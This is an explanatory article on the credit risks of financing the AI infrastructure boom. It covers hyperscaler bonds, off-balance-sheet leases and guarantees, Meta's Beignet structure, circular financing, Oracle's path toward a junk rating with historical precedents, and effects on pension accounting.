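Suppose a company sells $10 billion of 30-year bonds at 6% interest and spends all the money on chips that last five years. After five years the chips are worthless, but the company still owes the $10 billion, plus $600 million a year in interest for another 25 years. To keep the same computing capacity until the bonds mature, it would have to replace the chips five times.

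A lender who wanted the loan repaid within the chips' five-year life would ask for about $2.4 billion a year, and would only need the chips to earn enough in that time. The buyer of the 30-year bond needs the company to be profitable in the 2050s. At a 6% yield, about three quarters of that bond's value comes from payments due after the fifth year. Even if the first chips earn back twice their cost, the company can spend the money on newer chips or pay it to shareholders instead of saving it for bondholders.

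The holder of Alphabet's century bond depends even more on the company's survival, but very little on the repayment of principal, because at a 6% yield, $100 due in a hundred years is worth about 30 cents today.

Long bonds help protect creditors because the company doesn't have to refinance them soon. If it paid for data centres with one-year loans and investors panicked about AI, it could run out of money within months, even if its other businesses were doing well. The Bank for International Settlements paper *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) found that most hyperscaler bonds in 2025 had maturities of over five years, which locked in funding. Holders of these bonds are therefore fairly safe from a sudden funding crisis. Their risk is that the company declines slowly, in which case they can do little except sell.

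### Leases, purchase contracts and guarantees

A company can commit itself to large payments without reporting any debt. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the US Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion of such commitments at the five hyperscalers, Broadcom and Nvidia. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) recalculated the total from the companies' filings for dates near the end of June and got $3.18 trillion.

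| Type of commitment | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | $1.14tn | 36% |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93tn | 61% |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115bn | 4% |

The leases are the closest to debt. A company may agree to rent a data centre for 15 years while the developer is still building it. Under accounting rules, the lease goes on the company's balance sheet only once the company can use the building. The developer uses the signed lease to borrow money for construction. Microsoft has the most, with $329 billion of leases that have not started.

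These totals add up future payments at face value, which makes them look larger than an equivalent debt. If a company agrees to pay $1 billion a year in rent for 15 years, the total is $15 billion, but $9.7 billion invested today at 6% interest would cover all the payments. This is one reason the Federal Reserve warns that the figures aren't directly comparable with debt.

Applying the same discount to all $1.14 trillion of leases gives about $740 billion. If the five hyperscalers had signed all of them, counting them as debt would raise the group's leverage from 0.9 to 1.9 times its 2026 operating cash flow. If cash flow rises half as far as expected, the ratio at the end of 2029 would be 1.8 instead of 1.2. If cash flow doesn't grow, it would be 3.4. The leases are large enough to change a credit analyst's view of the companies, although leverage would still be moderate in all but the worst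 case.

Purchase contracts are different because the company gets something for its money. Alphabet's $707 billion covers supplies, energy and content, and many of these costs would already be in analysts' forecasts of its spending, so adding them to its debt would partly count the same spending twice. Creditors should still care about these contracts because many are "take-or-pay", which means the company has to pay even if it no longer wants the goods. A hyperscaler that decided AI had been a mistake therefore couldn't immediately cut its spending to zero.

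Guarantees are a small part of the total, but they tend to come due at the worst time for the company that gave them. It pays only if someone else can't, and AI companies and data-centre developers are most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak. The largest guarantee, which is too recent to be in the table, is from Nvidia. In August it agreed to pay up to $105 billion if a tenant at a planned Ohio campus, where OpenAI is to pay rent, becomes insolvent or stops paying rent. Among the five hyperscalers, Cape Fear Advisors counts $51.4 billion of guarantees at Alphabet, $28 billion at Meta and $3.3 billion at Oracle.

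### How Meta's Beignet deal works

Meta's campus in Louisiana combines a lease with a guarantee. Beignet Investor, a company that Meta doesn't own, sold $27.3 billion of bonds to pay for it in October 2025. The arrangement works as follows:

1. Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to build and own the campus. Blue Owl's funds took 80% of it and Meta kept 20%.
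2. Beignet, which holds the Blue Owl funds' share, sold the bonds and put money into the joint venture as construction required it. The bonds mature in 2049.
3. Meta agreed to rent the buildings when they are ready. The first lease period is only four years, and Meta can choose to extend it.
4. The joint venture uses the rent to pay its owners, and Beignet uses its part to pay the bondholders.
5. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years of operation and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a limit. This is a residual value guarantee.

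Suppose Meta leaves after the first four years, when Beignet still owes $25 billion, and the campus sells for $10 billion because demand for AI has collapsed. If the guarantee covers the whole $15 billion shortfall, Meta pays it and the bondholders lose nothing. The bondholders rely on Meta for repayment whether it stays or leaves, so Beignet's bonds depend on Meta's credit almost as much as Meta's own bonds do. Meta's guarantees total $28 billion, which is close to the size of Beignet's bond sale.

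The short lease gives Meta flexibility, but lenders accept the deal because of the guarantee. Without it, they would have to believe that another tenant would lease the campus in the 2030s.

Meta doesn't report the $27.3 billion as its own debt. Its filing, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, describes payments under the guarantee as "not probable", so Meta has recorded no liability for them. That is reasonable while Meta expects to stay. But if AI failed, Beignet's investors would start competing with owners of ordinary Meta bonds for Meta's cash. Meta had $83.7 billion of debt at the end of September 2026 and sold about $25 billion of bonds in early November. Beignet's bonds would add another quarter to those two amounts combined.

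The deal superficially resembles the vehicles that banks kept off their balance sheets before the 2008 financial crisis, and the European Central Bank sees parallels with both the dotcom and subprime bubbles (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Many of the banks' vehicles failed because they owned long-term mortgage debt and paid for it with loans lasting weeks or months. When lenders refused to renew the loans, the banks had to step in. Beignet's bonds run until 2049, so it can't fail in the same way. But in both cases, outsiders can find it hard to see who will pay if something goes wrong.

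### What the official estimates count

Official bodies and rating agencies published several very large totals in the autumn of 2026. These totals overlap, so adding them would count the same promises more than once.

The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), this figure includes issued debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, and is not an estimate of losses. Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) reports that the Bank counts SpaceX as a hyperscaler along with the usual five.

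| Source | Date | Amount | What it counts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | September 2026 | $2.8tn | Leases, purchase commitments and guarantees | The five hyperscalers |
| Federal Reserve | November 2026 | over $3tn | Leases not yet started, purchase contracts and guarantees | The five, Broadcom and Nvidia |
| European Central Bank | November 2026 | over $4tn | AI commitments outside reported debt | Big technology companies |
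| Bank of England | November 2026 | just over $4tn | Existing debt plus commitments | The five and SpaceX |

The Moody's and Bank of England figures are closer than they first appear. Adding the five hyperscalers' roughly $700 billion of debt to Moody's $2.8 trillion gives $3.5 trillion. The Bank of England's estimate is about half a trillion dollars higher, and SpaceX and contracts signed since Moody's compiled its figures could account for much of that difference.

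Moody's figure for the companies' commitments has grown eightfold in about three years, from $350 billion in 2023, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). The companies' reported debt has grown much more slowly, so an investor who watched only the debt would have missed most of the increase in what they have promised to pay. Mark Habib of S&P Global Ratings said in October that the largest hyperscalers may also have more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026).

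### When customers pay with the supplier's money

The forecast that cash flow will reach $2 trillion assumes that customers will pay for all this computing capacity. Some of the largest customers are AI companies that can't yet pay for it from their own profits, and the hyperscalers help fund them.

For example, a hyperscaler might invest $10 billion in an AI company that promises to buy $50 billion of cloud services over the next several years. The hyperscaler sells bonds to build the data centres, and analysts add the $50 billion to their forecasts of its revenue. The hyperscaler collects that revenue and repays its bondholders if the AI company succeeds. If the company fails, the hyperscaler loses both its investment and the expected revenue, but still owes the money it borrowed.

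The IMF examined 14 such deals announced since 2023 in its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*. According to The Culled Criterion's summary, hyperscalers led about $300 billion of equity investment in financially weaker AI companies, accompanied by about $650 billion of debt. In return, the AI companies committed to order about $1.4 trillion of services or chips. Even if they spent all $950 billion of the equity and debt on those orders, they would still need about $450 billion from their customers or new investors.

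The $1.4 trillion in commitments can account for only part of the growth that analysts expect in the hyperscalers' operating cash flow. That growth is also $1.4 trillion, but it is a yearly amount, while the commitments are revenue before costs, totaled over many years. The rest of the growth has to come from ordinary customers, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes real demand hard to gauge.

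In April, the IMF (2026) said hyperscalers were at the centre of circular financing but thought the effect on financial stability was modest. By October it warned that a disappointment could spread through AI companies that depend on each other, although its staff still thought that strong core businesses and cash reserves protected the hyperscalers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", but finds that the UK financial system has been resilient.

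Shareholders in the AI companies would probably lose money first, followed by lenders to data-centre developers with weak tenants. Lichtenberg reports that the Federal Reserve found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold most of the riskier parts of developers' debt. Holders of ordinary hyperscaler bonds would probably suffer later, through lower cash flow and claims on guarantees.

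Banks would be affected too. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities, according to the Federal Reserve. That is roughly 6% of the $15.5 trillion in assets that the eight largest held in 2024, although much of the exposure is to very safe borrowers. An investor who holds bank bonds to avoid depending on AI is therefore still lending to it indirectly, through a borrower with far less room for losses than Alphabet or Microsoft.

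## What happens if one of the largest borrowers loses its rating

Oracle is the only one of the five hyperscalers close to a junk rating, and investors already price its debt as junk. One more cut by S&P would not push its bonds out of the main investment-grade indices, because Moody's and Fitch both rate it a step higher than S&P does. If the other agencies also cut it to junk, about $94 billion of bonds would move into the high-yield market, which is roughly a fifth the size of the investment-grade market. The other four companies are so far from junk that Oracle is a poor guide to their future. But a downgrade of Amazon or Meta much smaller than a fall to junk could affect pension funds.

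### How Oracle came within one step of junk

In mid-2025 S&P and Moody's each changed their outlook on Oracle to negative, meaning a downgrade had become more likely. Moody's expected Oracle's debt to stay high and its free cash flow to become increasingly negative, according to *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025). S&P forecast that Oracle would spend almost $27 billion on capex in its financial year to May 2026. Oracle spent $55.7 billion, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026).

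Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds on 24 September 2025, including five-year notes at 4.45% (Oracle, *Final Pricing Term Sheet*, 2025). Its spread then rose by more than 75 basis points. A rise of that size would lower the price of a bond with a duration of 8 by about 6%, which is more than a year's interest.

The table shows how Oracle's borrowing costs changed over its later debt sales. The February spreads come from Newsquawk's *Oracle (ORCL) announces USD-denominated eight-parter, according to Bloomberg*, and the November interest rate and the share sales come from EconoTimes.

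| Date | What Oracle sold | Interest on five-year bonds | First spread offered on 20-year bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $18bn of bonds | 4.45% | |
| February 2026 | $25bn of bonds | | 200bp |
| June to August 2026 | $20bn of shares | | |
| November 2026 | $10bn of bonds, $10bn of shares | 7.45% | about 360bp |

Oracle paid three percentage points more to borrow for five years in November 2026 than it had 14 months earlier. Most of that increase is specific to Oracle, since the ten-year Treasury yield rose by only about 0.7 points in 2026.

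S&P cut Oracle from BBB to BBB- on 9 July 2026. Its analysts wrote that the AI infrastructure business was increasing Oracle's overall credit risk, Wisconsin Watch (2026) reports. Oracle had burned through nearly $24 billion in cash in its last financial year, and S&P thought the deficit could widen to $42 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). Cloud infrastructure made up 27% of revenue in the same financial year, and S&P expected it to make up almost 60% by the year to May 2028, according to PPC Land.

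S&P also called OpenAI a "key credit risk" for Oracle, because OpenAI accounts for about half of the $638 billion in contracts that customers have signed with Oracle (The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*). If OpenAI failed, Oracle would have data centres it couldn't fill.

Four days after the downgrade, S&P's analysts said on a call that Oracle's credit measures were not investment grade then. They kept its rating at investment grade because they expected its AI contracts to produce cash in their third to fifth years. Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, quotes the call in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (2026) and argues that S&P's numbers don't justify waiting. S&P forecasts that Oracle's debt will rise by 412% between 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs by only 271%. The average interest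 rate on the debt would have to fall by more than a quarter, which is harder to believe given the interest on Oracle's November bonds.

### Where the three agencies stand

| Agency | Rating | Steps down to junk | Outlook | Latest decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB- | 1 | Stable | Cut, 9 July 2026 |
| Moody's | Baa2 (equal to BBB) | 2 | Negative | Affirmed, 2 November 2026 |
| Fitch | BBB | 2 | Stable | Affirmed, 2 November 2026 |

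Moody's is worried about the cost of Oracle's build-out, which it thinks could exceed $500 billion including chips and leased buildings, and about the company's reliance on OpenAI, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). Fitch is less worried because Oracle has more than $37 billion of cash and securities and little debt falling due soon, about $10 billion in the year to May 2028, according to 东方财富网's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026).

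S&P warned that it could cut the rating again if Oracle's debt stays above 4 times EBITDA, or if free cash flow isn't positive before the financial year that ends in May 2029, 金融界 reports. Koharki also gives 2028 as the year that matters for cash flow. Oracle is not on course to meet either threshold. Its debt of $129.5 billion was about 4.3 times EBITDA on its reported numbers, according to Euronext. In October it promised positive free cash flow for the year to May 2029, which is a year too late, and analysts expect free cash flow of minus $36 billion for the year before.

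If S&P applies these conditions strictly, another cut by mid-2028 looks more likely than not. But S&P may be more lenient. It still rated Oracle BBB- in early December, more than a month after Oracle published its plan.

The plan also leaves Oracle short of cash. Oracle expects capex to peak in this financial year and the next, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle taps investors for US$20B to finance AI expansion* (2026). It has already raised the full $20 billion allowed under its promise to investors, which brings its cash to about $57 billion if Fitch's figure is the starting point. Analysts' forecasts imply that it will burn through roughly $54 billion between September 2026 and May 2028, and dividends at the current rate would take another $10 billion, leaving it about $7 billion short. EconoTimes reports that Oracle expects credit from suppliers, hardware provided by customers and advance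 payments to ease the strain on its cash. Without that help, it would have to cut its spending or dividend, or break its promise.

### What investors already charge

Investors have been much quicker than rating agencies to treat Oracle as a risky borrower. The clearest measure is the price of a credit default swap, a contract in which one side pays a yearly fee and the other covers the loss if the company defaults. Five-year protection on Oracle's debt cost 198 basis points a year in mid-July, a record at the time (赵, *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*). The price reached about 320 in early October and 377 in late November, a level that implies a junk rating, according to the *International Financing Review* (cited in Scott, 2026, *Credit Markets Brand Oracle*).

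The cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose to 385 basis points on 4 December, or $385,000 a year for $10 million of bonds, after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20% (BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*). If bondholders recovered 40 cents on the dollar after a default, that price would imply a 27% chance of default within five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of protection want to be paid for taking the risk as well as for the losses they expect.

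BriefTea also reports that Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47% that day. If these are the five-year bonds that Oracle sold a month earlier at 7.45%, their buyers had already lost about 4%.

### Which ratings decide whether the bonds leave the index

A company whose rating falls from investment grade to junk is called a fallen angel. Bloomberg's index uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings and ICE BofA's uses the average, so a one-step cut by S&P alone can't remove Oracle from either index. ICE converts each rating to a number (9 for BBB, 10 for BBB-, 11 for BB+), then averages the numbers and rounds the result. The table applies both methods to Oracle. Ba1 is Moody's equivalent of BB+, the highest junk rating.

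| S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Bloomberg (middle) | ICE BofA (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBB- (now) | Baa2 | BBB | BBB, stays | BBB, stays |
| BB+ | Baa2 | BBB | BBB, stays | BBB-, stays |
| BB+ | Ba1 | BBB | BB+, leaves | BBB-, stays |
| BB+ | Ba1 | BBB- | BB+, leaves | BB+, leaves |

Oracle would leave Bloomberg's index only after S&P cut it by one step and either Moody's or Fitch cut it by two. Reports that Oracle is one step from junk are correct about S&P's rating but overstate how close its bonds are to leaving the indices. Some investors have stricter rules that count only the lowest rating, so they would have to act on S&P's cut alone.

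Once enough agencies have cut the rating, the bonds move as follows:

1. The bonds stay in the investment-grade index until the end of the month. Many investors start selling at once, because they know what is coming.
2. On the last business day, the publisher takes the bonds out at their market price. The index has by then absorbed the whole fall in price, so anyone in an index fund has too.
3. Index funds sell on or close to that day, whatever the price.
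4. From the next day, the bonds count towards the high-yield index, and funds that follow that index start to buy them.

Few holders have to sell immediately. The two main funds tracking Bloomberg's corporate index would have to sell about $47 million of Oracle bonds. If index funds as a whole owned a tenth of Oracle's $94 billion of bonds, they would sell $9.4 billion. Actively managed investment-grade funds often have a few months to sell, or are allowed to hold a small amount of junk. Insurers can usually keep the bonds but need more capital. Forced sales would therefore be much smaller than $94 billion and would take place over months.

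### Room in the high-yield market

The $94 billion is an estimate by bfinance, which Hedgeweek reports. Stanciuc and 赵 both put Oracle's bonds in Bloomberg's index at $117 billion in July. The higher figure is probably face value and the lower one market value, which would mean that the bonds traded at about 80 cents on the dollar on average. (The $130 billion in the ranking estimates above ignores changes in price.)

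The US high-yield market is worth roughly $1.5 trillion, so adding Oracle's $94 billion would make the company about 6% of it. Ford, the largest fallen angel of 2020, had about $36 billion of bonds.

High-yield investors might not want that much of one company. Many of their funds follow an index that limits each issuer to 2%. If all of them followed it, they would need only about $32 billion of Oracle's bonds to match it. Others would have to hold the remaining $62 billion, such as insurers that kept their bonds or hedge funds that thought the price had fallen too far. If more investors sold, the price would have to fall further to attract buyers.

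An ordinary index investor would lose little if Oracle were downgraded to junk. Oracle is about 1.25% of Bloomberg's index, so even if its bonds fell another 20% before they left the index, the index would lose 0.25%. The investor would also miss any recovery afterwards, and bonds downgraded to junk have often regained some of their losses once the forced selling ended.

Losing its investment-grade rating would hurt Oracle more than most of its creditors. When S&P downgraded Oracle in July, it also cut the company's short-term rating to A-3, according to PPC Land, and few investors buy short-term company debt with that rating. Weeks before the downgrade, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data-centre operators. If similar requirements spread, a lower rating could force Oracle to put up cash as security before it gets electricity.

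### Ford and General Motors in 2005

The closest precedent is the downgrade of Ford and General Motors (GM). On 5 May 2005 S&P cut both from BBB- to junk, Ford by one step and GM by two. GM and its finance arm owed about $290 billion, and Ford and its finance arm about $160 billion. Much of this debt was short-term or secured on car loans, so it was outside the bond indices, but the two companies still became the largest issuers in the high-yield market.

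One of GM's main long-term bonds, due in 2033, fell from around face value at the start of the year to about 75 cents on the dollar in May. Most of the fall came before the downgrade, because GM had warned of a large loss in March. The average high-yield spread rose from under 3 percentage points in March to about 4.5 in mid-May, but much of the increase reversed over the summer. The high-yield market absorbed the bonds, although many funds switched to indices with a 2% limit on each issuer because they didn't want so much car debt.

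Oracle resembles GM in its size and in how far its bonds fell while it was still investment grade, which makes a sudden collapse on the day of a downgrade less likely. But GM was losing customers, while Oracle's revenue grew by almost 30% in its latest quarter, as Scott reports. GM's debt was better backed in one respect, though, because much of it financed loans that millions of drivers were repaying. Oracle's data centres depend heavily on one customer that isn't yet profitable.

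GM went bankrupt in 2009, but Ford kept paying its creditors and regained its investment-grade rating in 2012. A junk rating means a higher chance of default, but a bondholder who can wait may lose more by selling at the low point than by holding on.

### WorldCom in 2002

WorldCom, a US telecoms company, is the worse precedent. In May 2001 it sold $11.9 billion of bonds, at the time the largest bond sale by a US company. In April 2002 Moody's cut it from A3 to Baa2, the rating Oracle has now, and on 9 May cut it three more steps to junk. Its ten-year bonds then traded at roughly half their face value.

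In late June WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investment, which made it look profitable when it wasn't. Its bonds fell to about 15 cents on the dollar. The company filed for bankruptcy on 21 July with about $41 billion of debt, and most bondholders eventually received about 36 cents on the dollar. High-yield funds that had bought the bonds in May as a bargain lost heavily, and the high-yield index fell about 7% in June.

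Telecoms companies such as WorldCom borrowed to build networks for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they expected, and hyperscalers could make the same mistake with data centres. Rating agencies also cut WorldCom by several steps at once, so a two-step cut by Moody's or Fitch, which would take Oracle below investment grade, is plausible.

WorldCom's fraud makes it an imperfect comparison for Oracle. WorldCom's creditors lost so much so quickly because its reported profits were partly false. Investors in Oracle can see how much cash it is burning, but they disagree about how much its contracts will earn later. If those contracts earn less than expected, creditors' losses would probably come more slowly, and Oracle's older software business would still be worth something to them.

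### Whether the other four could follow

People usually answer worries about Oracle by pointing to the other four companies' much stronger ratings. Amazon and Meta would have to fall seven steps to reach junk, Alphabet nine and Microsoft ten. A company whose debt is 0.7 times its EBITDA would need almost six times as much debt to reach 4 times EBITDA, the limit S&P set for Oracle. S&P also thinks Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare data centres for their own services, according to The Decoder.

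The reply is convincing for the period of Apollo's forecast. Oracle's cash flow is small compared with its building plans, and the other hyperscalers have this problem to a much lesser degree. If Oracle left the index, the forecast would fall one company short, but that alone would give investors little reason to expect another to leave.

They all share some of the pressure, however. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free operating cash flow across the five and SpaceX in both 2026 and 2027. A strong rating, such as Meta's current AA-, can also be lost well within the life of a 30-year bond. S&P still rated GM in the A range in 2001, less than four years before it became junk, and Moody's still rated WorldCom in the A range three months before it went bankrupt.

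### How a smaller downgrade could affect pension funds

Amazon and Meta are both rated AA-, so a one-notch downgrade would move them into the A range and out of AA bond indices. That would not be a crisis, but Altaf Kassam argued in a column summarised by Hedgeweek that it could make pension funds look worse off in two ways at once.

A company has to report today's value of the pensions it will pay in the future. It calculates this value with a discount rate, which is the return it assumes it could earn in the meantime. It usually takes this rate from the yields on AA corporate bonds. If the rate falls, the company needs more money today to make the same payments.

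Suppose a pension fund owes $200 million in 15 years, and all AA bonds yield 5%. The fund needs $96.2 million today, and has exactly that. AI companies make up a third of the AA index, about the share that MetLife found, and the fund holds $16 million of their bonds. Investors then become nervous about AI, and the yields on these bonds rise to 5.6%. At a duration of 8.4 years, the fund's AI bonds lose about 5%, or $0.8 million. Later the agencies downgrade the companies from AA to A. For simplicity, nothing else changes.

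| Stage | Average AA yield | Value of pensions owed | Fund's assets | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.0% | $96.2m | $96.2m | none |
| AI bonds fall but remain AA | 5.2% | $93.5m | $95.4m | $1.9m surplus |
| AI bonds leave the AA index | 5.0% | $96.2m | $95.4m | $0.8m deficit |

While the AI bonds are still in the index, their higher yields raise the average yield and therefore the discount rate. This lowers the reported value of the pensions, so the fund seems to have gained from the fall in bond prices. The downgrade removes these bonds, the highest-yielding in the index, so the discount rate falls and the reported value of the pensions rises by $2.7 million. The fund still owns the bonds, and if the downgrade pushed their price down further, the deficit would grow.

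The discount rate falls only if the departing companies' bonds yield more than the rest of the index. Most hyperscalers' bonds now yield more than those of similarly rated borrowers. If they yielded less than the rest of the index, their departure would raise the discount rate and make the pensions look cheaper. The effect would also probably be smaller than in the example, because Amazon and Meta are only part of the AI third and the agencies might not downgrade them together.

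Pensioners receive the same amount, and in the US the cash a company must pay into its pension fund might not change either. US funding rules use the yields on bonds rated A or higher, so bonds from a borrower downgraded from AA- to A+ would still count.
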